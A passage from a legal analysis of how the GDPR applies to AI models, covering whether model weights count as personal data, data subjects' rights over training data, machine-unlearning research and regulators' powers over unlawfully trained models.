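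D64 is right that the developer has to prove anonymity. *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) draws the same conclusion from a French case against the health website Doctissimo, which could not defend itself by saying that nobody had demonstrated a risk. But a rule that treats every model as personal data assumes that no developer can ever prove anonymity, which is plainly wrong for very small models.

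D64 was responding to a consultation by Germany's federal regulator. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, report that a sixth of the 30 submissions described language models as always anonymous, a sixth as never anonymous, and two thirds as anonymous or not depending on the risk. One public body wrote that a language model is always anonymous, and another that it treats language models as not anonymous because the conditions for anonymity are hardly realistic in practice. The law firm VISCHER (2024) also rejected both the "always" and the "never" view.

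### The EDPB's test

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB first sets aside models that developers design to provide personal data from the training data, such as a voice generator fine-tuned to imitate one person. These are never anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if both of these risks are insignificant:

- that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
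- that somebody obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The risks must be insignificant "for any data subject". The developer must consider everyone who might reasonably obtain the model, including people who were never meant to have it.

"Insignificant" does not mean zero, but a model still fails the test if one treasurer's phone number can be extracted from it, even if the data of a million other people cannot. The test is also hard to reconcile with the expectation that chatbots answer factual questions about people. If a user asks when the Belgian prime minister was born and the model answers from its weights, the user has obtained personal data about somebody in the training data. Read literally, the test therefore means that almost no general-purpose chatbot counts as anonymous. The EDPB does not draw this conclusion and insists on deciding case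 by case, but it is hard to see how the developer of such a model could avoid it.

A regulator that receives a claim of anonymity can look at several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the regulator checks |
|---|---|
| Sources | Whether the developer chose suitable sources and left out inappropriate ones |
| Data preparation | Whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data and filtered out irrelevant personal data |
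| Training method | Whether it discouraged the model from fitting single examples too closely, and used techniques such as differential privacy |
| Outputs | Whether it made leaks through queries less likely |
| Audits | Whether anyone reviewed the code and confirmed that the developer built the model as planned |
| Attack tests | How the model withstood membership inference, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and similar attacks |
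| Documents | The impact assessment, the data protection officer's advice, the ratio of training data to weights, and who ran the tests |

No single piece of evidence is decisive, and a successful test shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. If the evidence does not convince the regulator that the measures worked, the regulator can find that the developer broke the accountability principle, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

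The amount of testing needed depends on who can access the model. The EDPB accepts that a regulator might reach different conclusions about a model open to the public and one that only employees can use.

### How a developer tests its own model

CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) sets out a procedure for applying the opinion. The developer first looks for warning signs: names or exact addresses in the training data, unusual individuals, duplicates, a large number of weights relative to the amount of data, or published attacks on similar models. In most cases it then has to attack its own model, starting with the easiest method.

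When an attack succeeds, the developer can stop and assume that every type of data in the training set is equally exposed, or it can try harder attacks to learn which types are at risk. CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a language model on web pages and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries extract some personal data from the web pages. If the hospital stops there, it has to treat the medical reports as equally easy to extract. Further tests might show that the reports are harder to extract, and the hospital would then need less strict safeguards.

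If a model does not qualify as anonymous, its developer can still build a system around it. The system must give users no way to access or copy the model, and the developer must always test the whole system against attacks. If the remaining risk is insignificant, CNIL accepts that *use of the system* may fall outside the GDPR, although the GDPR still applies to the model itself.

If somebody extracts personal data from a model that the developer had judged anonymous, the developer must consider whether this is a data breach. It has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach that is likely to put people at risk. CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model in serious cases. The developer might not be liable if its analysis was thorough and the attack was new and unforeseeable.

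Developers currently choose their own tests, which makes the results hard to compare. In its 18-month PANAME project, CNIL is working with other French public bodies to develop a shared software library for testing the privacy of models.

### Whose ability to identify people counts?

The phrase "means reasonably likely to be used" does not specify whose means matter. In *Breyer* (2016), German federal websites had stored their visitors' IP addresses, but only the internet providers knew which subscriber was using each address. As Stalla-Bourdillon explains, the CJEU considered whether the website operator could realistically get that information. After a cyberattack, the operator could go to the authorities, who could obtain the subscriber's name from the provider, so the addresses could be personal data for the operator too.

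The CJEU developed this relative test further in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. The Board still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the Board when it collected them.

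The relative test helps model developers less than it might seem, because a language model has no equivalent of the key that the Board kept and Deloitte lacked. Anyone with the weights, a computer and a good prompt can try to extract the treasurer's number, so two companies with the same weights have roughly the same means of doing so. Someone's ability to extract the number depends mainly on whether they have access to the weights.

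A model can also be personal data for a developer that cannot identify anyone from it, if the developer gives the model to others who can. In *Scania* (2023), a case about vehicle identification numbers, the CJEU held that data can indirectly become personal for a company that passes them to someone who can identify the person.

Before the judgment in *SRB*, Stalla-Bourdillon criticised the court for focusing on the intended recipients of data and saying little about attackers. This is a serious gap for models, because the people who try to extract training data are rarely the developer's intended customers.

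### Applying the draft anonymisation guidelines

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) fill that gap with a long list of possible attackers, including rogue employees, journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. Data that meet all three of the guidelines' criteria are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis.

- **No record isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of attributes relating to one person.
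- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record to another record about the same person in a different dataset.
- **No inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data being tested and does not simply follow from general knowledge or facts about the population.

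The first two criteria suit tables better than language models, whose weights have no row for each person. The EDPB discusses models mainly under the third criterion. It points out that a prompt can bring out new information about a particular individual, and that a model fails this criterion if the inference is also meaningful.

To check whether an inference relies on somebody's data, the developer can compare the model with one trained without those data. If the model infers that Marta probably speaks Dutch, and a model trained without her post would infer the same, the inference does not rely on her post. If the model outputs that she is leaving Tiensestraat in March, it very likely learned that from her post. Retraining a large language model to check one person's data is impractical, so the EDPB also lets the developer show that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

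This comparison gives a sensible result for email addresses that the model guesses, which reveal nothing from the training data about their owners. A guessed address is still personal data once the model outputs it.

An attack can count even if it works on only one person, but the attacker must have enough confidence in the result. The EDPB gives the example of someone who infers the salaries of all the employees in a company and gets one right, which doesn't count because the attacker can't tell which one it is. A model that produced a thousand phone numbers might pass as anonymous for the same reason if nobody could tell which one was real, though a web search will often identify it.

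If a dataset mixes personal and anonymous data and the holder does not treat them separately, the GDPR applies to the whole dataset. No one can reliably separate one person's memorised number from the rest of a model's weights, so that number could be enough to make the GDPR apply to the entire model.

The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes the distinction between learning about a population and leaking facts about one person, but argues that the guidelines are too difficult to apply, citing their broad list of attackers and a lack of technical standards. This criticism is fair, especially for small developers. A company with five employees can test its model against a few known attacks, but it cannot say much about what a foreign intelligence agency might do.

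### Three models compared

Suppose a developer trains a language model on a large web crawl in which 200 pages list the treasurer's phone number. The developer publishes the weights and also offers the model through a website that filters out phone numbers. Suppose also that a bank trains a fraud classifier on the payments of 200,000 customers, for its own staff to use.

| Model | Who can reach the weights? | Is it likely to be personal data? |
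|---|---|---|
| Language model with public weights | Anyone | Yes, unless the developer has unusually strong evidence |
| The same model behind a filter | The developer and its hosting company | Yes for the developer; perhaps not for users of the website |
| Fraud classifier | A few employees | Probably not, if it is simple and contains no trace of unusual customers |

The developer of a public language model has to allow for unknown attackers and for methods that do not exist yet. It can forbid extraction in the licence, but people can ignore the ban, and the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban like a legal one. The developer also cannot recall the model file when attacks improve. Training with differential privacy would give it a much better argument that the model is anonymous, though the argument would be weaker for a number that appears on 200 pages of the training data.

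When a developer offers a model through a website that filters its output, the filter does not change whether the weights are personal data for the developer, because the developer can switch it off. If the filter withstands serious testing and users cannot access the weights, CNIL's approach may take their use outside the GDPR as far as the memorised data are concerned. The filter has to catch addresses and stories about people's health as well as phone numbers, because the training crawl contains all of these. If the website can search the internet, its answers may also contain personal data that were never in the model.

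The fraud classifier might multiply each of 30 facts about a payment, such as the amount and the hour, by a weight, then add up the results and one more number. The 30 weights and the extra number would take up about 124 bytes, far too little to store 200,000 customers' histories. The model has learned that large payments at three in the morning are suspicious, which is not information about any particular customer.

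A different method could change that answer. Some classifiers, such as nearest-neighbour models, keep training records and compare new cases with them, so they contain personal data by design. A decision tree can also include a branch that describes a single customer, such as a man over 95 in a particular village. For CNIL, rare cases like this are enough to require an attack test, even if the model only makes predictions.

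Even with anonymous weights, the bank processes personal data whenever it scores a customer's payment.

### Do the weights contain a copy? Two copyright rulings

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law, and in November 2025 two of them gave different answers. *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a ruling by the Munich Regional Court (LG München I), concerned a claim by GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, about the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions without web search, such as what the words of a song were, and it produced versions of the lyrics.

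The court held that the model was a reproduction of the memorised lyrics because they were fixed in it, even though training had broken them up into parameters and nobody could identify a separate block of data containing them. The case is pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, as its weights did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal.

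The two rulings conflict less than they seem. GEMA presented lyrics that the model had output, while the London case did not depend on proof that particular photographs were still in the weights. Both rulings are consistent with a model containing some, but not all, of its training data.

The Munich ruling is the more useful of the two for data protection because it contradicts two of HmbBfDI's premises. The court did not accept that breaking a text into parameters means the model no longer contains it. It also recorded that researchers can detect memorised text without the training data, by measuring how confidently the model predicts each word. HmbBfDI had thought they needed the data for comparison.

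Neither ruling settles whether a model is personal data. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, so it does not cover the treasurer's phone number, and a model could paraphrase Marta's whole post without copying it. The GDPR protects information about people in any wording, even if the information is wrong, but only if somebody could identify the person by reasonable means. That condition is irrelevant to whether a song has been copied. The lyrics were also a particularly easy case because they are famous and appear on many websites.

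### What the answer means for releasing, selling or hosting a model

| Activity | If the weights are anonymous | If the weights are personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing them | The GDPR does not restrict it | The developer discloses personal data and needs a legal basis for doing so |
| Selling a copy | The buyer has no GDPR duties for the file | The buyer becomes a controller for its own use of the file |
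| Hosting them for a developer | The host needs no data processing contract for the file | The host is normally a processor and needs a written contract and adequate security |
| Sending them outside the EU | No restriction under the GDPR | The GDPR's rules on international transfers apply |

If the weights are personal data for the developer, they are also personal data for the developer's hosting company, even if the host cannot extract anything from them itself. This is because the EDPB assesses a company that handles data on someone else's behalf from the perspective of whoever decides why and how to use the data.

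The strongest practical objection to treating models as personal data is that it would burden companies that only use them. A bakery that downloads a language model to write its menus would become responsible for the phone numbers of people it has never heard of and could not find in the file. CNIL accepts that everyone who uses such a model has obligations, but it expects the provider to do most of the work and the safeguards to depend on what someone could extract from the model. It has promised further guidance on those obligations. Until then, the bakery's best protection is to use a provider that has published its tests.

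A developer that considers its model anonymous should also recheck that whenever it changes the model. Fine-tuning on support tickets, for example, can add personal data to weights that had none. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, whether the model is anonymous also affects its later use.

### The Digital Omnibus and the definition of personal data

The Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data largely resembled the ruling in *SRB*, but it went further. Information would not have become personal data for a company merely because a later recipient could identify the person. A developer that published a model's weights could have argued that it had no reasonable means of identifying anyone itself, even if people who downloaded the weights did. The ruling in *Scania* weighs against that argument.

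The Council's position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an article on pseudonymisation. The article is unlikely to help developers of language models much, because a phone number and its owner's name are in the same model weights. If the Council prevails in the negotiations with Parliament, the relative test would continue to apply through the CJEU's case law, and regulators and eventually the CJEU would still have to decide whether a model is personal data.

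## What can a person demand once their data have been used in training?

A person can ask a developer to provide a copy of their data, or to correct or delete the data, and can object to the data being used. These requests work best when they concern the training dataset or the model's answers. A developer can delete a forum post from a dataset in seconds, but nobody has a reliable way to delete it from a trained model without a lot of computation.

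The four rights are access (Article 15), rectification (Article 16), erasure (Article 17) and objection (Article 21). They cover the weights only if the weights are personal data. The developer must reply within a month, or within three if requests are complex or numerous. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) applies each right to datasets and models. For Marta's post about the lemon tree, the results would be roughly these:

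| Right | Training dataset | Weights | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the post, any labels added to it, and what the developer knows about its source | Whether tests show that the model memorised it | Examples of answers that contain her data |
| Correction | Fix a wrong label, such as a false age | Retrain on the corrected data, if proportionate | Filter out the false statement |
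| Erasure | Delete the post | Retrain without it, if proportionate | Filter out her details |
| Objection | Leave the post out of future training | As for erasure | As for erasure |

### When the developer cannot tell whose data it holds

Under Article 11, a developer that does not need to identify people does not have to keep or collect extra data to identify them. If the developer can show that it cannot identify Marta, Articles 15 to 20 do not apply unless she provides information that lets it find her. She still has the right to object under Article 21, but a developer that cannot find her post cannot leave it out of training.

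Marta could send her username or the address of the page. CNIL allows the developer to ask for proof of identity only if the developer reasonably doubts that the data are hers. The developer may use what she sends only to handle her request. CNIL suggests indexing scraped pages by web address, but does not require developers to keep every address. A developer that keeps poor records may therefore have fewer requests to grant, although it must still document its sources well enough to show that it complies with the GDPR.

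The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint to the Dutch regulator by a person who had asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data used to train any model. The first reply did not satisfy them, and OpenAI gave a fuller one in October 2024, after the Irish regulator had taken up the complaint. OpenAI said it had no index of its training data by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but did not find this person's. The complainant did not answer the regulator's last message, so the case ended in May 2025 without a ruling on whether that search was enough.

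The search would not have been enough for Marta, whose post contains a username and a street but no email address. OpenAI acknowledged that such a search cannot find everything about a person.

CNIL recommends that developers of generative AI have a procedure for testing, with carefully chosen prompts, whether the model itself has retained someone's data. The developer may ask Marta for prompts that she thinks reveal her data. If the developer finds nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, it should tell her so.

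### Objecting before and after training

A person has the right to object when the developer relies on legitimate interest or a public task as its legal basis for using their data. They have to give reasons specific to their situation, for example that a violent former partner is looking for them. The developer must then stop using their data unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim.

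The developer will rarely have such grounds before training, because a model that learns from billions of pages does not need Marta's. The developer has a much stronger argument after training, when it can say that stopping would mean rebuilding the model.

Some companies, including Meta and LinkedIn, let people opt out without giving a reason. This goes further than Article 21 requires, although regulators do not always distinguish the two. For example, the Data Protection Commission reminded people of "their right to opt-out of AI model training" in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026). A developer that has not offered an unconditional opt-out can still ask for reasons. If a developer counted such an opt-out as a safeguard in its balancing test, it must honour it, or the test no longer supports the training.

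An opt-out doesn't help people who don't know their data are being processed. According to the same statement, several companies had planned to train on private messages extracted through AI agents that users connect to their email or messaging accounts. People who wrote to those users would probably never have known about the training. The regulator told the companies that this would break the GDPR, and they promised not to do it.

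The timing of an objection matters as much as the reasons for it. If Marta objects before training, the developer can remove her post from the training data. OpenAI told the Dutch complainant that it would filter their verified data out of future training runs, which leaves existing models unchanged. A developer that removes Marta's post also has to keep a little information about her to identify what to exclude, or its next crawl may collect the post again.

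A person who objects successfully can also demand erasure under Article 17. Other grounds for erasure are that the developer no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis applies, or that the processing was unlawful. Article 19 requires a developer that has shared its dataset to tell the recipients about any correction or deletion, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

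### Following one request: "I did not murder my children"

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian man in noyb's complaint of 20 March 2025, had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. In the complaint, noyb accused OpenAI of breaching the GDPR's accuracy principle.

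If Holmen asks the developer to correct the false story under Article 16, the developer can first search the training data, but it will very likely find no page containing the accusation and so nothing to correct. The model probably produced the story by combining his name with general patterns in texts about crimes and trials, and no single weight contains the false claim. The developer can instead block the answers, give the model access to accurate web pages, or train it further so that it stops producing the story. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results.

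The developer might reply that an invented story is not personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, thinks this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. Holmen has a strong case by that test, because he asked a factual question and the answer combined the invented crime with his full name and details resembling his real life. If a user had asked for a crime novel with Holmen as the villain, the result would be harder to classify.

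A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes does not solve the problem of false answers, because it appears beside true answers too and gives readers no reason to doubt a particular false one. A noyb lawyer quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also said that "a tiny disclaimer" clearly isn't enough.

noyb had brought a simpler case in April 2024, about a wrong date of birth. The complaint did not name the person, but Max Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. OpenAI told him it could not stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date. It could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. When he asked for access to his data, he reportedly received only account information, as datenschutz notizen noted.

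Neither complaint appears to have produced a decision on whether blocking an answer satisfies Article 16. According to the timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator first tried to settle the 2024 case, then decided that it was not solely responsible. The Irish regulator passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending at the end of that year. Ireland now also leads the Holmen case, which was still pending in November 2026, twenty months after noyb filed it.

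### What blocking achieves

ChatGPT no longer produces the story about Holmen, a change that noyb attributes to the chatbot's access to web search. This removes most of the practical harm to him, since his main fear was that somebody would read the story and believe it.

But the weights may be unchanged, so the model could produce the story again without web search or in reply to a differently worded question. A filter also cannot supply the correct information. Blocking every answer about Schrems's date of birth blocks the correct date along with the wrong one, and blocking a name prevents the model from answering questions about everyone who shares it.

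CNIL accepts output filters where retraining would be disproportionate, provided the developer shows that the filters are effective and that people cannot get around them. It prefers filters that apply general rules against producing personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who have complained, because a blacklist can reveal who is on it. For example, if a chatbot answers questions about every councillor in a town except one, users can infer that this councillor probably objected.

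noyb's argument that hiding false information is not enough would be stronger for memorised text, such as the gardening club treasurer's phone number, than for an invented story. In Holmen's case there may be no stored accusation to erase, only a tendency to produce one.

### Machine unlearning: starting again without the data

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without losing what it learned from the rest. The surest method is to delete those data and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining a large language model takes enormous computing power, and the developer must still have the original dataset and be able to find the data in it.

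A cheaper exact method is to split the dataset into shards and train a separate model on each. The system combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. If Marta's post is in shard 7, the developer deletes it and retrains only that model. With S equal shards and k requests that each concern one randomly placed record, the expected number of models to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

With 20 shards, one request requires retraining one model, 20 requests require retraining about 13, and 100 require retraining nearly all of them. The treasurer's phone number appears on 200 pages, so it would probably be in every shard, and removing it would then mean retraining all 20 models. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which seriously handicaps a language model that needs a great deal of text.

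### Do approximate methods remove data or hide them?

Approximate methods adjust the existing model. A common one, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training, so the program changes the weights to make the model *worse* at predicting the data it should forget. To protect everything else, developers often add a second term and maximise

error on the data to forget + λ × similarity to the old model on other data

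where λ sets how much the second goal counts.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of this general kind in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number, trained a model to memorise these facts, and then made it unlearn some of them. After one version of gradient ascent, the model typically produced nonsense when asked for a postcode. But the researchers recovered up to 97% of the unlearned postcodes by choosing, at each step, the letter or digit to which the model assigned the lowest probability. This worked because the method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking.

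The 97% is the most striking result. The attack requires the model's probabilities for each character, which are available to anyone who downloads published weights but not to an ordinary chatbot user. Hu and colleagues also point out that some methods presented as unlearning change only the prompt or the way the system picks words, so the original model remains intact.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder to read answers from the intermediate layers. In one example, a model was meant to forget that a stag party took place in 2005. Its final answer was 2004, but the decoder still read 2005 from a layer shortly before the last. Brief further training on a small part of the forgotten material also restored much of the rest.

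Their own method targets the information in the layers directly. After the same retraining attack on news articles, word-for-word recall was 61% lower than with a rival method designed to resist such attacks, but recall of facts was only 19% lower. This is an improvement, but a developer using the method could not promise Marta that her street could no longer be recovered from the model.

An easy test can also mislead a developer. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that a model may refuse one form of a question and answer another with the same meaning. The recovery experiments show that developers cannot safely assume a good benchmark score means the knowledge has become inaccessible. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes this assumption as the usual one behind such tests. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Xu, Du and colleagues,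 adds that testing only the model does not establish that information has been removed from connected databases and memories, or that it stays removed after later updates.

### Deleting one person's data can expose another's

Even exact retraining without the deleted data can cause a model to reveal other people's data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on encyclopedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, each only once. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, noted which addresses it produced, deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first had not. It took four rounds of deletion and fine-tuning before the same prompts produced no new addresses.

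Removing a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. To rule out chance, the researchers retrained five models without deleting anything, and these revealed fewer different addresses. The newly exposed addresses had apparently already been close to memorisation, and were revealed once the most strongly memorised ones were gone.

The experiment covered only fine-tuning and email addresses, so it does not show how large the effect would be when a company retrains a whole language model. It is still a good reason for developers to test the model for other people's data after granting a deletion request. They should not use it to refuse the request, because nobody should have to leave their data in a model to protect strangers.

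Further training can also make it possible to extract personal data that a model was trained on earlier. Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that they could extract only after training the model on more text. When they removed text containing similar names and trained again, they could extract only 10 of them. A developer that tells a person its model has not retained their data may therefore be wrong after a later update.

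### When may a developer refuse because retraining costs too much?

The EDPB warns in its draft scraping guidelines that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. It lists this among the consequences for people, and more serious consequences make it harder for a developer to rely on legitimate interest. CNIL treats the same difficulty as a reason a developer may sometimes refuse a request.

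The two positions are compatible, because the EDPB's applies to plans to train a model and CNIL's to requests about a model that already exists. Together, though, they give developers an awkward incentive, because a company that passes the EDPB's test can cite the cost of retraining against anyone who later asks for deletion.

CNIL limits what a person can demand by weighing the cost of complying against the sensitivity of the data and the harm they could do. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a language model that correctly describes public figures' functions. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In another example, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution, even though the customer never objected to being in the training data.

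If retraining is feasible, the developer can collect requests and handle them together, using filters until the next version is ready. It should then give its customers the new model and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. This works for a company that runs its own chatbot, but a developer who has published the model's weights can only ask people to delete their copies.

CNIL's approach is sensible but has a gap in its legal basis. Article 17 contains no general exception for expensive deletions. CNIL reaches one by treating erasure as mostly a consequence of the right to object, which a developer can override on compelling grounds. That reasoning does not cover unlawful processing, which is a separate ground for erasure. It also fits Article 16 badly, because the right to have false data corrected has no such exception. A court could still read a proportionality limit into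 both articles, but Holmen has a better argument than CNIL's guidance suggests.

The EDPB's draft suggests that an unlearning algorithm might one day replace filters or retraining for sensitive data, if it could guarantee deletion. None of the approximate methods tested here comes close to guaranteeing it.

### Are these rights empty without a way to delete?

If developers could refuse every request on the ground that deletion is technically impossible, people's rights over the model would have no practical effect, and the companies with the least control over their models would have the fewest duties. noyb rejects this excuse in its complaints against OpenAI, treating the company's inability to correct a date or a false accusation as itself a breach of the GDPR.

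People can still get useful results without any change to the model's weights. They can have a post removed before the next training run, have a false accusation kept out of the model's answers, and complain to a regulator or sue if the company does neither. CNIL also warns developers that, as techniques improve, they may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

This reply is convincing in Holmen's case, because he knows which company made the statement and what is wrong with it. It is much less convincing in Marta's. She may never learn that a developer copied her forum, and if she does, her request may by then reach only the next model. CNIL concedes that current solutions are not always satisfactory. It advises developers to anonymise the training data or, failing that, to make sure the finished model is anonymous, which would leave far fewer requests that nobody can properly carry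 out.

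## What happens to a model that was trained unlawfully?

A company can sometimes keep using a model that was trained in breach of the GDPR. This depends mainly on whether the model still contains personal data, and also on who is using it and what that company could have found out about how it was trained. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB considers three situations: the developer uses the model, another company uses it, or the developer anonymises it before anyone uses it.

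The EDPB uses "unlawful" to mean training without a valid legal basis. This part of the opinion does not cover other breaches, such as a poor privacy notice. The CJEU made a similar distinction in 2023 (case C-60/22), holding that a German authority's lack of the required records did not by itself make its processing of an asylum seeker's file unlawful.

Suppose a start-up copies two million profiles from a marketplace where freelancers list their past clients and hourly rates. It does so despite the site's ban on scraping, and only logged-in members can see the profiles. The start-up skips the balancing test and trains a language model on the profiles to estimate what a freelancer earns. One profile belongs to Marta, who translates manuals in the evenings. A bank wants the model so that it can check the incomes self-employed people state on loan applications.

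### The start-up runs the model itself

The model outputs Marta's clients and her rate when given her name, so it contains personal data. The start-up processes that data whenever it runs the model.

If a regulator orders the start-up to delete Marta's data, the start-up cannot keep using the data in the model. Without such an order, the unlawful training does not automatically make running the model unlawful. Training and operation may have separate purposes, and each then needs its own legal basis.

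If the start-up relies on legitimate interest to run the model, it has to take the original breach into account in its balancing test. The start-up would probably fail that test, because freelancers who showed their rates only to other members could hardly expect a chatbot to repeat them to strangers.

The EDPB says only that unlawful training "may impact" later use of the model, which leaves regulators wide discretion. National law can be stricter. The EDPB mentions Article 2-decies of Italy's data protection code, which prohibits the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules. A developer in Italy would find it harder to argue that running the model should be judged separately from training it.

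### The bank licenses the model

Now the start-up gives the bank a copy of the weights. The bank becomes the controller for its own use, and a regulator would assess the two companies separately. The bank has to show that its own processing is lawful, even though it did not scrape anything. The EDPB therefore expects the bank to check whether the developer trained the model unlawfully.

The check should cover the source of the data, including whether they were leaked, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. It should be more thorough if using the model creates serious risks for the people in the training data.

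The bank should ask for the list of scraped sites, the dates, the written balancing test and the results of attacks on the model. With the list alone, the bank could find the problem by opening the marketplace and seeing that it requires a login. If the start-up refused to name its sources, the bank could not later claim that it had no reason for suspicion.

#### Can the bank rely on the developer's word?

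The bank can give the developer's word some weight but cannot rely on it alone. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness, must sign a declaration that includes compliance with EU data protection law. The EDPB lets regulators take this declaration into account but does not treat it as conclusive. A promise in the licence may entitle the bank to money if the start-up lied, but it does not give the bank a legal basis.

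The bank must also consider the breach in its own balancing test. The EDPB gives some credit for filters that the later user cannot bypass. A bank that holds the weights can usually remove a filter, so the filter would help more if the bank could use the model only through the start-up's website.

If the start-up later has to erase Marta's data, Article 19 may require it to tell the bank about the erasure. The bank should have a plan for managing without the model.

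#### Denmark checks Microsoft Copilot

Danish state bodies faced the same problem as the bank when they wanted to use Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise reports and draft decisions about citizens. Kammeradvokaten's *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet* (2025), a memo from the Danish government's legal adviser, concluded that courts would most likely find personal data in the models behind Copilot. If so, the state bodies would be processing that data and would have to check how Microsoft and OpenAI had trained the models.

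The lawyers had little to check. They could not readily find a list of the models that Copilot used, and Microsoft referred them to OpenAI's published descriptions. OpenAI described the training data for GPT-4.5 as a mix of publicly available data, data from partners and datasets it had built itself, with filters to reduce personal information. This description does not identify the websites OpenAI copied.

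Kammeradvokaten nevertheless considered the planned uses lawful. It warned of some litigation risk, because no regulator or court had yet decided how thorough the check must be, and advised the state bodies to prepare an exit strategy. If a government can pass the check without learning where the data came from, the check does little to protect the people in the training data.

Official findings are easier to look for but not much more informative. Data Protection Report's *The EDPB Opinion on training AI models using personal data* (2025) noted that the EDPB's emphasis on sanctions raised questions for companies using other firms' language models. Italy had just fined OpenAI, but the court in Rome has since annulled that finding, so companies can no longer rely on it.

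### The start-up makes the model anonymous first

The start-up could instead use the profiles to build a much smaller model that holds only the average rate for each of 300 occupations in ten regions, leaving out groups of fewer than 50 people. If this model passes the anonymity test, the GDPR does not apply to it. The EDPB concludes that the original breach should not affect the model's operation, whoever runs it.

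This is because the GDPR regulates the processing of personal data. Running the small model does not process Marta's data, so the earlier breach does not make running it unlawful. The bank still needs a legal basis to process the loan applicants' data that it feeds into the model, but the start-up's scraping does not affect that basis.

CNIL considers it good practice for a developer that calls its model anonymous to share the analysis behind that claim. The bank should ask for it, because if the claim is wrong, the bank is using a model that contains personal data.

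### What can a regulator order?

Article 58 gives every supervisory authority the same corrective powers. Applied to the start-up, the main ones are:

| Power | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|
| Warning or reprimand | Warn that planned scraping would probably break the law, or formally criticise scraping that already has |
| Order to comply | Set a deadline for answering Marta's objection or correcting a practice |
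| Limit or ban | Stop the training or the use of the model, temporarily or permanently |
| Order to erase | Make the start-up delete personal data and tell the companies that received them |
| Fine | Charge the start-up up to €20 million for training without a legal basis |
| Suspension of transfers | Stop the start-up from sending personal data outside the EU |

Article 58 doesn't mention models. The EDPB reads it as allowing a regulator to order the deletion of the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator may order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. The regulator can consider the risks to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible.

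The regulator can also consider whether retraining would solve the problem. If the start-up could retrain without the profiles for €40,000, it would have a weak case for keeping the old model. The developer of a very large model could argue much more convincingly that retraining would cost too much, so the proportionality test may favour developers who spent the most on unlawful training.

In a 2024 case about a Hungarian local authority (C-46/23), the CJEU held that a regulator can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data on its own initiative, even if the data subject has not complained. The CJEU confirmed later that year (C-768/21) that a regulator does not have to use its corrective powers for every breach it finds and can refrain if a measure is not necessary.

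### Has anyone in Europe had to delete a model?

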